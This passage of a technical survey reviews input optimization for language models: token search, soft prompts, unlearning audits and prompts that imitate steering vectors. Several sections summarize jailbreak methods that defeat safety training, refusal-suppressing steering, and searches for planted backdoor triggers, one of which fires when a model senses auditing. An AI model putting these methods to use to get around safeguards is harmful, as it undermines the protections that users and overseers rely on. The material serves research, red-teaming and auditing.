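The second was that a penalty might make the prompts easier to interpret. Three raters, one of them an author of the study, scored prompts for 60 features from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). A moderate penalty did not significantly change the ratings of GCG's prompts. Even without a penalty, prompts with higher activations were generally easier to interpret (a correlation of 0.65). ADAPT's prompts received clearly higher ratings than those from either version of GCG.

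These results are evidence against penalizing unusual text at a constant rate from the start of the search, but not against favoring fluent text in general. ADAPT also penalizes unusual text, mainly in later rounds, and takes many of its tokens from the model's own predictions. The raters also had an explanation of each feature and a set of dataset examples, so they were judging whether a prompt matched a known pattern. This may require less fluency than discovering an unknown pattern.

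*ContextBench* and *ADAPT* also disagree about whether EPO or GCG is better. In *ContextBench*, Graham and colleagues tested 205 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and EPO beat GCG on 92 percent of them. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG beat EPO on 63 percent. Much of this disagreement comes from the scoring. Graham and colleagues counted only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a range they chose to match human writing, and most of GCG's prompts fell outside it. Cardoso and colleagues used the highest activation, however strange the prompt.

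The cross-entropy range works like a perturbation budget, so the two studies measured success under different budgets. Cardoso and colleagues also used GCG to optimize six prompts independently and took the best result, whereas EPO's prompts tend to become variants of one another.

Graham and colleagues found a better way to combine fluency with high activation. Their method, EPO-Inpainting, periodically freezes the tokens that contribute most to the activation, plus some others chosen at random, and uses a second language model to rewrite the rest. Unlike single swaps, this can change several tokens at once. EPO-Inpainting beat standard EPO on 60 percent of the features and lost on 37 percent.

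A fluency penalty does not guarantee sensible text, however. In one *ContextBench* task, the search had to edit a sentence in a story about a politician's healthcare plan so that the model would call the plan "rash" instead of "sound". EPO produced a nonsensical sentence about shingles, fever and headache, which made the medical meaning of "rash" more likely. The edit achieved the objective but revealed nothing about what leads the model to describe a plan as hasty.

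### The text round trip

A search over tokens can return a sequence that nobody can type. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which splits text into bytes and then merges frequent pairs in a fixed order. The same text always gives the same tokens, but many token sequences spell the same text. For example, as *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains, "cat" could be a single token or "c" followed by "at", yet the tokenizer returns only one of these. A user who can send only text can therefore submit a token sequence $t$ only if it survives being written out and tokenized again:

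$$\mathrm{enc}(\mathrm{dec}(t))=t$$

Text generated normally by a language model sometimes fails this test too. *Look It Up* (2026) cites a study of Llama 2 7B by Yan and Murawaki. In that study, the round trip typically affected fewer than 0.3 percent of tokens but 33.6 percent of 200-token texts. If each token independently had a 0.2 percent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in 200 tokens would be $1-0.998^{200}$, or about 33 percent.

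*Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) proves, for three common types of tokenizer, that a sequence which fails the round trip will still fail after any further tokens are added to its end. Failure rates vary between models, but the highest rate that *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) measured was only 4 to 5 percent of generated texts, for a small Qwen model solving maths problems.

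Optimized token sequences are far more likely than normally generated ones to change when they are decoded to text and tokenized again. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolbox for testing language models, reports that 56.4 percent of 750,000 candidate prompts from 3,000 GCG runs changed in this way. A likely reason is that swaps often place a token next to one that the tokenizer would merge with it. If the search puts "c" in front of "at", for example, the tokenizer may turn the pair into "cat". Normal generation rarely produces such pairs, because the model learned from text that the tokenizer had already merged.

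GCG usually discards these candidates before testing them, so the 56.4 percent is not the failure rate of its final prompts. However, according to *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), GCG keeps the failing candidates if every candidate in a round fails.

Older filters also check the optimized part of the prompt by itself, so they miss merges with the surrounding text, such as the markers that chat software adds to a user's message. *AdversariaLLM* tokenizes the whole conversation instead. An older filter rejected 54.7 percent of the same candidates, so the average difference is small, but it affected 94 percent of the runs. In some cases, up to 15 percent of the candidates that passed the older check were unreachable.

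Errors in handling tokens can also make a model look safer than it is. The new filter and other corrections, such as fixing misplaced spaces, increased attack success rates on some models by up to 28 percent.

A prompt may still work even if converting it to text and tokenizing it again produces different tokens. *Broken Tokens?* reports that language models perform well on ordinary tasks with alternative tokenizations. A prompt optimized for one exact sequence may be more fragile, but the researcher can check by measuring the objective on the retokenized text. The mismatch is still milder than for a soft prompt, whose vectors usually don't match any tokens.

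### Hits and misses in text search

A prompt that survives the round trip is an ordinary input, so a researcher can check a hit by giving the text to the complete model. Misses are harder to interpret, but Graham and colleagues could count them because they had planted the triggers themselves. They fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B to answer science questions wrongly whenever a password appeared in the prompt, then searched for text that made wrong answers more likely.

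When the password was the single token "flower", EPO recovered it in 5.1 percent of cases and GCG in 2.5 percent. Trying every entry in the vocabulary would almost certainly have found it. Both methods failed every time on passwords of two or three tokens. An incomplete password has no effect on the answers, so neither the gradient nor the forward passes can show that the search is getting closer.

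A better objective can help more than a better optimizer. Another of Graham and colleagues' models gave wrong answers when the prompt suggested that someone was auditing it. When EPO optimized directly for wrong answers, it never found text resembling this trigger. They then trained a simple classifier to detect the trigger from the model's activations, and had EPO optimize text to push the activations in the direction the classifier had learned. The resulting prompts caused wrong answers in nearly 100 percent of cases. However, training the classifier required examples of the trigger, which an auditor looking for an unknown trigger would not have.

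Discrete search tends to understate what inputs can make a model do, and tests of safety measures show the same tendency. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adapted stronger searches to 12 defences and achieved success rates above 90 percent against most of them. For most of the 12, the original tests had found almost no successful attacks.

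## Searching over continuous token embeddings

A researcher who has a language model's weights can skip the tokens and search over embeddings directly. In the usual setup, the model $M$ stays frozen and the optimizer adjusts a soft prompt $P$ of $L$ vectors, which sits beside the embeddings $e(x)$ of an ordinary text $x$:

$$P^{*}=\arg\min_{P\in\mathbb{R}^{L\times d}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(M([P;\,e(x)]),\,y\big)\Big]$$

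Here $d$ is the number of values in one embedding, and $\ell$ is the loss on the desired output $y$. Replacing $\ell$ with the negative of an activation turns the search into feature visualization.

Soft prompts are easy to optimize because the model's output changes smoothly with their embedding vectors. One backward pass gives the exact gradient for every position, so a single step can update them all, whereas GCG needs a batch of forward passes to change one token.

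*Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) measured the benefit on a benchmark of fill-in-the-blank facts, such as people's birthplaces. With BERT, an early language model, handwritten prompts retrieved 31.1 percent of the facts, AutoPrompt's optimized tokens 42.2 percent, and soft prompts 48.6 percent. Handwritten prompts still did better on countries' capitals, retrieving 68.0 percent against at most 60.7 percent for the other methods. The search could have returned the handwritten prompt itself, so it either missed a better solution or overfitted its training facts.

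*Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in tests of safety training, searches over continuous embeddings reached their objective about 10,000 times faster than comparable searches over tokens.

### A peak between the tokens

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with embeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The objective is $J(v)=\exp(-20d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance from $v$ to the point (0.45, 0.45).

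| Embedding | $d^2$ | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.45) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0.405 | 0.0003 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0.505 | 0.00004 |

A search over embeddings can reach a score of 1, but projection then returns the token at (0, 0), which scores about 3,300 times lower. The score halves when the embedding moves 0.19 from the peak, and the nearest token is 0.64 away. No other conversion method could do better, because (0, 0) is the best token available.

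Projection can also miss a token that scores well. Suppose the objective depends only on the sum of the two coordinates, with $J(v)=\exp(-20(v_1+v_2-0.9)^2)$. The point (0.45, 0.45) still scores 1 and still projects to (0, 0), which now scores less than a millionth, while the token (1, 0) scores 0.82. The embedding (0.9, 0) also scores 1, but it projects to (1, 0). The token obtained after projection therefore depends on which of these equally good embeddings the search stops at.

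### The loss from projection in real models

A soft prompt can do one thing while its nearest tokens describe another. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, searched for such cases by adding a penalty to the task loss:

$$\ell'(P)=\ell(P)+\frac{\gamma}{L}\,\lVert P-e(t)\rVert_2^2$$

The penalty pulls the soft prompt towards the embeddings of a chosen text $t$, and $\gamma$ sets its strength. Each $t$ was one of 62 texts unrelated to the task, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences. The table shows the results for GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters. "Overlap" measures how closely the words of the projected prompt match the chosen text.

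| Task | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, with penalty | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98% |
| Film reviews, 5 classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 96% |
| Type of answer sought | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86% |

A soft prompt that classifies film reviews could thus project to the instructions for a different task with almost no loss in accuracy, so the projected text is an unreliable guide to what a soft prompt does. Khashabi and colleagues looked for these prompts deliberately, so their experiment shows that such prompts exist, but not that an ordinary search usually ends at one. Very short prompts of this kind were harder to find. With only four vectors, the overlap stayed below 60 percent when the prompt still solved the task.

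An embedding can evidently stay close to real tokens without behaving like them. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (Li, Fung et al., 2026) reports attacks on safety training that succeeded with changes so small that projecting the embeddings back to tokens returned the original text exactly.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the loss more directly in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*. They optimized a single embedding that, placed before a maths problem, keeps a reasoning model from finishing its answer. After projection, the loss typically returned to its level before the search.

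To find out why, they trained two such embeddings from different random starts and tested points on the straight line between them. The loss stayed low around both ends, so the embeddings tolerated small changes. After projection, the loss was high along the whole line. They conclude that projection usually changes an optimized embedding by more than it can tolerate, as in the three-token example.

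They then tried to make the embedding more tolerant by adding random noise at every step. The search still succeeded with noise about ten times as large as the typical spread of values in the model's embedding table, but projection ruined the result. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to any particular direction, so an embedding can tolerate a lot of noise and still fail when projection moves it in a direction that matters.

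Projecting every few hundred steps and then resuming the search did not help either. The loss jumped at each projection and then recovered, but the jumps did not shrink. Projecting with other distance measures also failed. None of these experiments searched over tokens directly, so a text prompt with the same effect may still exist.

### Searching with projection in mind

A search that projects after every step and continues from the projected token can easily get stuck. In the three-token example, a step from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.1) projects straight back to (0, 0), so the next step starts from the same place. PEZ, which Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, avoids this by keeping a soft prompt in the background:

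1. It projects the soft prompt to the nearest tokens.
2. It calculates the loss and its gradient at those tokens.
3. It applies that gradient to the soft prompt, not to the tokens.

Small steps now add up until another token becomes the nearest. This is the straight-through estimator again, with the embedding table as the codebook. When the objective depends on the sum of the coordinates, the gradient at (0, 0) is positive along both axes, so PEZ eventually reaches (1, 0) or (0, 1), where the score is 0.82. With the original objective, its score can't exceed 0.0003.

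Wen and colleagues compared PEZ with soft prompts on GPT-2 Large. The first column gives accuracy with only a fixed template around the text.

| Task | Template only | PEZ | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 80.8% | 88.1% | 93.4% |
| News topics, 2 training examples per class | 58.3% | 70.9% | 74.9% |
| News topics, 4 training examples per class | 58.3% | 74.2% | 79.9% |

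PEZ kept 58 to 76 percent of the soft prompt's improvement. Much of this may come simply from searching over tokens, since two methods that project after every step reached 87.6 and 88.3 percent on the film reviews.

Restricting the search to tokens can also help. Wen and colleagues optimized prompts to match a picture according to CLIP, then gave them to a version of Stable Diffusion that uses the same text encoder. On four sets of pictures, the images generated from PEZ's tokens had an average similarity to the originals of 0.60 to 0.71, compared with 0.41 to 0.55 for soft prompts. Optimizing the soft prompts had probably raised the CLIP score in ways that did not help the image generator.

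Relaxations instead let the search move through continuous values but push it towards values that project well. In a method by Geisler and colleagues, the model receives a weighted average of the token embeddings, as with the one-hot substitute for Chameleon's tokenizer, and the optimizer adjusts the weights. Averaging alone would not ensure that the result projects well, because (0.45, 0.45) is itself an average of the three tokens, with weights 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. The method therefore also limits how evenly the weights can spread.

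*Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (Chacko, Biswas et al., 2024) instead adds a penalty on the squared distance from each optimized vector to the average token embedding. Most token embeddings lie near this average, so a vector that stays close to it usually moves less when projected.

They tested whether the projected prompts could overcome the safety training of five open models, with 200 requests. An embedding search without the penalty succeeded on 5 to 25 percent of the requests, depending on the model. Geisler and colleagues' method succeeded on 7 to 39 percent. The search with the penalty succeeded on 32 to 61 percent, and it matched or beat GCG on every model.

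The penalty may not account for all of the improvement, because Chacko and colleagues also changed the optimizer in other ways. A gap probably remains, since Schwinn and colleagues reached success rates close to 100 percent when they gave the embeddings directly to several of the same models, though they used different requests and a more generous definition of success.

### Testing whether a model has forgotten

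Projecting optimized embeddings onto tokens matters only when the analysis is about what someone can type. Someone who has the weights can use a working soft prompt directly.

If a strong embedding search fails, a text prompt of the same length is unlikely to succeed. Every text prompt of $L$ tokens corresponds to one point in the space of soft prompts of length $L$, so the best soft prompt is at least as good as the best text prompt of that length. Embedding search also takes little enough compute that developers can run it inside adversarial training.

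Schwinn and colleagues used embedding search to test unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. A developer may want to remove private data, copyrighted text or dangerous information. The reasoning is that if a soft prompt brings the knowledge back, the weights must still contain it.

Their main test used a version of Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. They wrote 55 questions with short answers and optimized a soft prompt to make the model begin a cooperative reply. The target text did not contain the answer. They then let the model continue and counted a question as answered if the correct answer appeared in any reply they collected during the search.

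| Model and method | Questions answered |
|---|---|
| Original model, one attempt | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, one attempt | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, 100 random samples per question | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, soft prompt | 25.5% |
| Unlearned model, soft prompt, also decoding intermediate layers | 30.9% |
| Unlearned model, soft prompt and random samples combined | 38.2% |

The unlearned model clearly retained a good deal of information about Harry Potter. But the comparison with the original model is uneven, because the original had only one attempt at each question. Random sampling without optimization recovered nearly as many answers as the soft prompt, so a much simpler test was enough to expose this model's weak unlearning.

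A soft prompt with one vector did at least as well as one with 20 vectors, and a prompt shared by all the questions did better than a separate prompt for each. Schwinn and colleagues suspect that larger or more specialized prompts overfit to the cooperative opening. A shared prompt optimized on a quarter of the questions recovered 28.6 percent of the answers to the remaining questions.

They also used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. They trained Llama 2 on it, then made the model unlearn 1 percent of the data. Without a soft prompt, the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones was 0.26 or 0.28, depending on the unlearning method. Soft prompts raised it to between 0.49 and 0.54. But word overlap can rise even if the model recovers no facts, for example if it merely returns to writing fluent sentences about the question. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge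 that they did not test whether aiming for a cooperative reply makes the model invent more.

### Retrieved from the model or supplied by the prompt

An optimized soft prompt may contain the answer instead of retrieving it from the model. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) optimized soft prompts to make models produce the exact answers in TOFU, a dataset about invented authors, and counted how many vectors this took. Llama 2 needed 2.95 vectors on average after training on TOFU, and between 3.06 and 3.40 after unlearning it, depending on which of seven methods was used. A Llama 2 that had never been trained on TOFU needed 3.07. None of the differences was statistically significant.

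Optimized embeddings made models produce random strings, which no model could have memorized. A single vector was enough for 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much information one vector can hold. A vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each can hold up to 32,768 bits, whereas choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,256 conveys only about 17. In practice, one optimized vector enabled Llama 3.1 8B to predict a 1,568-token passage with at least 99 percent accuracy when given the correct preceding tokens at each step.

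The result was the same for old books, which the model had probably seen in training, and for fan fiction published after its release. For random words, the limit was 792 tokens. The original training therefore helped the model predict ordinary language, but there was no sign that having seen a particular text made it easier to reproduce. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) adds tokens one at a time to find exactly where perfect reproduction fails, and reports that the frozen model sets this limit.

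These experiments discredit any unlearning test that optimizes towards the answer itself. They weaken the Harry Potter test less, because its search never used the answers. That test also found correct answers to questions that were not used for optimization, and a prompt could not simply have stored those answers.

Yet a prompt can help with new questions without retrieving specific knowledge. Zhong and colleagues found that 60 percent of their training facts about native languages had the answer "French", so a prompt that always elicits "French" would often be right. To measure this effect, they split the facts into those a model could predict from patterns in the training data and those it apparently could not. Soft prompts beat handwritten ones by 34 percentage points on the predictable facts (75.6 percent against 41.5) and by 9 points on the rest (33.0 against 24.3). The second gain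 is better evidence of retrieval, although their filter may have missed some patterns.

Even invented data can have such patterns. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy then rose on questions it had not seen, although facts about one invented author should not help it answer questions about another. Testing on new questions is therefore not enough to rule out that the search itself improved the model's answers.

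Feng and colleagues extend the objection to discrete prompts. In an earlier study, an optimized 100-token prefix raised an unlearned model's accuracy to 55 percent on nearly 1,300 four-option questions. They estimate that storing that many correct answers takes about $1300\times\log_2 4\times0.55\approx1430$ bits, and that the prefix can hold about $100\times\log_2 32000\approx1500$ bits.

The calculation shows only that the answers would fit in the prefix. The earlier search used fewer than ten questions, so it lacked most of the answers it would have needed to store. The concern is more serious for soft prompts, since a single vector can hold far more information than this prefix.

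Feng and colleagues also trained a copy of a small Llama model until it had memorized the test questions, optimized a prefix on that copy using seven of those questions, and gave the prefix to the original model. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. They interpret this as knowledge passing through the prefix, but the prefix may simply have made the original model better at answering multiple-choice questions. Optimizing a prefix on the original model would help distinguish these explanations.

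Running the same search on a model that never saw the data would settle the matter for unlearning. Zhong and colleagues ran a version of this control on a network with random weights. AutoPrompt retrieved nothing from it, but soft prompts still produced some correct answers, mostly by eliciting the most common one. This is a weak control, however, because a random network has not been trained on language, and a prompt may exploit patterns much better through a trained model.

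A stricter control for TOFU is a model with the same architecture and training, except that its data never included the authors to be forgotten. The researcher would optimize soft prompts of the same length on both models, using the same number of steps and targets that do not contain the answers. They would then compare the models on new questions. If the search recovered 30 of 100 answers from the unlearned model and 5 from the control, most of the recovered knowledge must have come from the unlearned model's weights. If it recovered 28 from the control instead, there would be little evidence that the unlearned model had kept anything.

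## Optimizing internal activations and asking whether an input can produce them

A soft prompt can take any value, but it still enters the model at the bottom and passes through every layer. With the weights in hand, a researcher can skip the early layers and change activations inside the core model. The best-known way to do this is activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations at one layer while the model reads a prompt and writes its answer. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, write the steered activation at position $i$ as

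$$\tilde r_i=F(\tilde r_{<i},\,s_i;\,\Theta)+\lambda v$$

The function $F$ computes the activation from the current token $s_i$ and the earlier activations, which steering has already changed. The model's weights are $\Theta$, the steering vector is $v$, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

Researchers usually calculate the steering vector $v$ as a difference of means. They run the model on two sets of prompts, such as requests it refuses and requests it answers, and subtract one set's average activation from the other's. If the averages are $(3,1)$ and $(1,1)$, then $v$ is $(2,0)$. $v$ points in the direction along which the two averages are farthest apart, so the subtraction solves a small optimization problem exactly. They can also find $v$ by gradient ascent on any other objective.

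A search over activations is the least constrained search in this family, because it can set the activations at a layer to any state that a text, a picture or a soft prompt would produce there, and to many that none of them would. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) makes the first part of this explicit by expressing the effect of an added prompt as an intervention on activations. It is much less clear whether an input can reproduce the effect of a given intervention. A single steering vector makes the same change at every position, so it explores only a small part of activation space, but possibly one that contains no states an input can produce.

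Whether an input can produce the optimized activations matters for safety testing. Mishra and colleagues cite work in which a single steering direction could switch a chatbot's refusals on or off. A user of a hosted chatbot can do the same only if some prompt has that effect.

### Recovering a prompt from its activations

An easier problem is to start from activations that a prompt did produce and find that prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, different prompts give different last-token activations with probability 1, so these activations identify the prompt that produced them. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) adds that the remaining difficulty is finding the prompt efficiently.

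Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SipIt, which needs the activations at every position of one layer. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens until one produces a matching activation. It keeps that token and moves to the next position. For a prompt of 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, this takes at most about a million trials, compared with about 10<sup>94</sup> possible prompts.

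SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order instead of using the gradient to choose them took over an hour. PEZ, which accounts for projection during its search, recovered none of the prompts.

Different activations can still be very close. Among 100,000 prompts, the two closest first-layer activations in Llama 3.1 8B were 0.001 apart. SipIt tolerates some error, though, because if the activations for any two candidate tokens are at least $\Delta$ apart, an error smaller than $\Delta/2$ leaves the correct token's activation nearest.

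### A proof that every output has an input

A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that this holds for the blocks from which most language models are built. Such a block normalizes its input, applies some continuous function $f$, and adds the result to the original input:

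$$g(x)=x+f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

The normalization LN limits the length of the vector that $f$ receives, so the length of $f$'s output can never exceed some number $M$. To produce a chosen output $y$, one needs an input with

$$x=y-f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

The right-hand side maps the ball of radius $\lVert y\rVert+M+1$ into itself. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a continuous map from a ball to itself has a fixed point, which here is the required input.

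In one dimension, the intermediate value theorem can replace the theorem about balls. Suppose a block can shift its input by at most 2, and the desired output is 5. An input of 3 gives at most 5, and an input of 7 gives at least 5. The output varies continuously with the input, so some input from 3 to 7 gives exactly 5.

The same proof works for whole sequences of vectors, and a stack of surjective blocks is also surjective. The result depends only on the block's structure, so training doesn't affect it. Ordinary attention without the normalization and the residual connection is not generally surjective. As Jiang and Haghtalab point out, even a function that returns its input unchanged is surjective, so surjectivity doesn't show what a model has learned.

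Jiang and Haghtalab tested the idea on GPT-2 with 20 sentences from 2025 news articles, which the model could not have seen, and 25 strings of random words. Gradient descent found input vectors that made the network output each of the 45 texts. These vectors were free embeddings, as the theorem assumes. Jiang and Haghtalab state that the theorem does not directly apply to typed prompts.

It also does not cover a model that continues from its own output. They prove that if a transformer receives its first output vector as its next input, the second output vector must lie within a fixed distance of the first, so some pairs of outputs are impossible no matter what the starting embeddings are.

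### A proof that steered states have no prompt

Mishra and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. A model with a limited context length accepts only finitely many prompts, so its natural activations are separate points in a continuous space. Adding a random vector to one of them has zero probability of exactly producing another.

A steering vector calculated from the model's own activations is not random, so the proof needs another step. Take two prompts, and treat the squared distance between a steered activation of one and a natural activation of the other as a function of the weights:

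$$g(\Theta)=\lVert r'_k(\Theta)-\tilde r_i(\Theta)\rVert_2^2$$

Here $r'_k$ is the natural activation at position $k$ of the second prompt. The two activations are equal only where $g$ is zero. If the network uses smooth components such as the GELU activation function, $g$ is real-analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, $(\theta-2)^2$ is zero only at $\theta=2$, and a number drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being exactly 2.

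It is therefore enough to find one set of weights for which $g$ is not zero, and Mishra and colleagues construct one by hand for each kind of prompt pair. With randomly initialized weights, a given pair then almost surely does not collide, and Nikolaou and colleagues had shown that this kind of guarantee still holds after a finite number of gradient descent steps. Since there are finitely many prompt pairs, the probability that any of them collides is also zero.

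A separate theorem shows that even if a steering vector is chosen to match a natural activation at one position, the steered and natural activations almost surely differ at the next position.

The proof for difference-of-means vectors also assumes that the prompts in each of the two sets vary in length, and that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. Chat models violate the second assumption because their template starts every prompt with the same tokens. But the template appears in both sets, so its contribution should cancel in the subtraction, and the conclusion probably still holds.

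### Why both theorems can be true

| | Jiang and Haghtalab | Mishra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted inputs | any sequence of embedding vectors | sequences of real tokens |
| What must match | any chosen sequence of output vectors | a steered activation, exactly |
| Result | a matching input always exists | almost surely no prompt matches |

Suppose a model consists of one block that doubles a number, and its two tokens have embeddings 0 and 1. The natural activations are 0 and 2, and steering by adding 0.3 changes them to 0.3 and 2.3. Because the block is surjective, there are embeddings that would produce these values exactly (0.15 and 1.15), but no token has either embedding, so no prompt produces either steered activation.

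Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem also applies to the stack of blocks below the steered layer in a full language model, so some sequence of embeddings produces the steered activations of a whole prompt. Mishra and colleagues' theorem implies that this sequence almost surely does not consist of real tokens' embeddings. The first theorem's guarantee covers only the prompt, because the tokens the model generates afterwards have ordinary embeddings, while steering continues to change their activations.

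### Looking for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each with about a billion parameters or fewer. They used one steering vector that suppresses refusal and one that gives the model a malicious persona, with ten prompts for each.

SipIt recovered the original prompts from natural activations in all three models. With steered activations, it failed at the first token every time because no token in the vocabulary produced a close enough activation. The first position is a strict test because it has only one natural activation per vocabulary entry. When the researchers chose the nearest token at every position anyway, they usually recovered the original prompt, and the model responded to it as it would without steering.

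SipIt considers only prompts of the same length as the original. To test longer prompts, the researchers used in-context learning, preceding the request with up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers. They then measured how far the activations for the request and its answer were from the steered ones.

In the Llama model, the distance from the steered activations was smallest with no examples in the prompt and grew with the number of examples. In the other two models, it stayed flat or rose slightly. Yet with 32 or 64 examples, the Llama model often stopped refusing, so the prompt produced a change in behaviour similar to that from steering while moving the activations away from the steered ones.

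In an even simpler test, the researchers showed the Llama model a steered answer and told it to copy the text. It copied the answer word for word, but its activations still did not match the steered ones. This is not a useful attack, since copying reveals nothing new to a user, but it shows that the same output can come from different internal states.

### Close states and similar behaviour

Mishra and colleagues conclude that successful steering is no evidence that a user could cause the same behaviour with a prompt. Successful steering indeed doesn't prove this, but their theorem concerns exact equality, so it doesn't show that a prompt can't cause the behaviour either.

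Suppose the natural activations were the numbers 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1. A random number between 0 and 1 would have zero probability of equalling any of them, but it would always lie within 0.0005 of the nearest one. The theorem also applies to a steering vector a million times weaker than usual, which would almost certainly leave the model's answer unchanged.

The result by Nikolaou and colleagues that no two prompts share an activation is another reason for caution. If a behaviour required one exact internal state, only one prompt could cause it, but a model often gives the same answer to a question and its paraphrase.

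Real computers do not reproduce activations exactly. Processing several inputs together slightly changes the results, so Mishra and colleagues had to accept approximate matches in SipIt. Their theorem assumes exact arithmetic and does not cover quantized models, which store numbers at low precision, although a test with a 4-bit Llama model gave similar results.

A stronger theorem would need to bound both distance and sensitivity. Suppose a natural activation lies within $\varepsilon$ of a steered one, and the objective $J$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance. Then

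$$|J(r')-J(\tilde r)|\le K\varepsilon$$

With $K=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the prompt's score is within 0.2 of the steered score. If the nearest natural activation is far away, this bound is not very informative, because a prompt may cause the behaviour through a quite different state. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work.

Their comparison of attacks shows that such prompts can exist. On six ordinary chat models, an attack that controlled only text, including the start of the reply, overcame refusal 77 to nearly 100 percent of the time, compared with 98 to 100 percent for steering. A seventh model, hardened by latent adversarial training, resisted the text attack but not steering. These rates count any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a success, so they probably overstate how often the models gave real help.

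### Suffixes that imitate steering

A direct test is to use steered activations as the target of a search over text. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, did this in a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, dated August 2026. The search uses GCG to choose a suffix $s$, a string of tokens added to the end of a prompt $x$, that minimizes

$$\mathcal L(s)=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{p}\left\lVert a_{\ell,p}([x;s])-t_{\ell,p}\right\rVert_2^2$$

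$a_{\ell,p}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $p$ with the suffix, and $t_{\ell,p}$ is the activation when a steering vector replaces the suffix. The sum covers four layers and the few template tokens between the user's text and the model's reply. This target is much easier than the one Mishra and colleagues set, because the suffix doesn't have to match activations at the positions of the original prompt or the generated answer.

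One steering vector made models answer English questions in German. At a steering strength of 2, optimized suffixes did the same for 87 to 100 percent of 30 prompts on four models. On Gemma 2 2B, the suffixes succeeded for 86.7 percent of prompts, compared with 90 percent for the steering vector itself.

Akar also optimized soft suffixes, which consist of free embedding vectors. The table shows the percentage of prompts that the models answered in German.

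| Model | Steering strength | Text suffix | Soft suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1 | 53.33 | 96.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 | 86.67 | 93.33 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1 | 80.00 | 93.33 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 2 | 96.67 | 70.00 |

At strength 1, restricting suffixes to real tokens seems to lower success considerably, especially for Gemma. Some of that gap may be chance or rounding, since running Gemma at higher numerical precision raised the text suffixes' success from 53 to 70 percent. At strength 2, the gap nearly disappears for Gemma and reverses for Qwen, whose soft suffixes often produced empty answers. Akar treats soft suffixes as an upper bound. This is reasonable for how closely a suffix can match the activations, but the Qwen result shows that it does not hold for behaviour.

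Projecting the soft suffixes to their nearest tokens gave no German answers, as expected from earlier experiments with soft prompts. A direct search over tokens did find text that imitated the steering vector, but a researcher who had tried only projection might have concluded that no such text existed.

Matching the steered activations more closely did not always produce more German. Akar trained a single suffix on 20 prompts and tested it on 30 new ones. On Gemma, it worked for 73 percent of the new prompts. In another run, a larger language model rewrote the suffix into readable text halfway through the search, and success on the new prompts rose to 97 percent, although the final distance to the steered activations was about the same.

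Matching activations at more positions can even give worse results. Akar also placed the optimized text before the prompt, where it can influence the prompt's activations. At strength 2, matching only the template positions gave German answers for 60 percent of prompts, while matching the prompt positions as well gave 33 percent.

A user can simply ask for an answer in German, so finding a prompt that produces one is a modest achievement for an optimizer. It is still a clear counterexample to the idea that prompts cannot produce steered behaviour.

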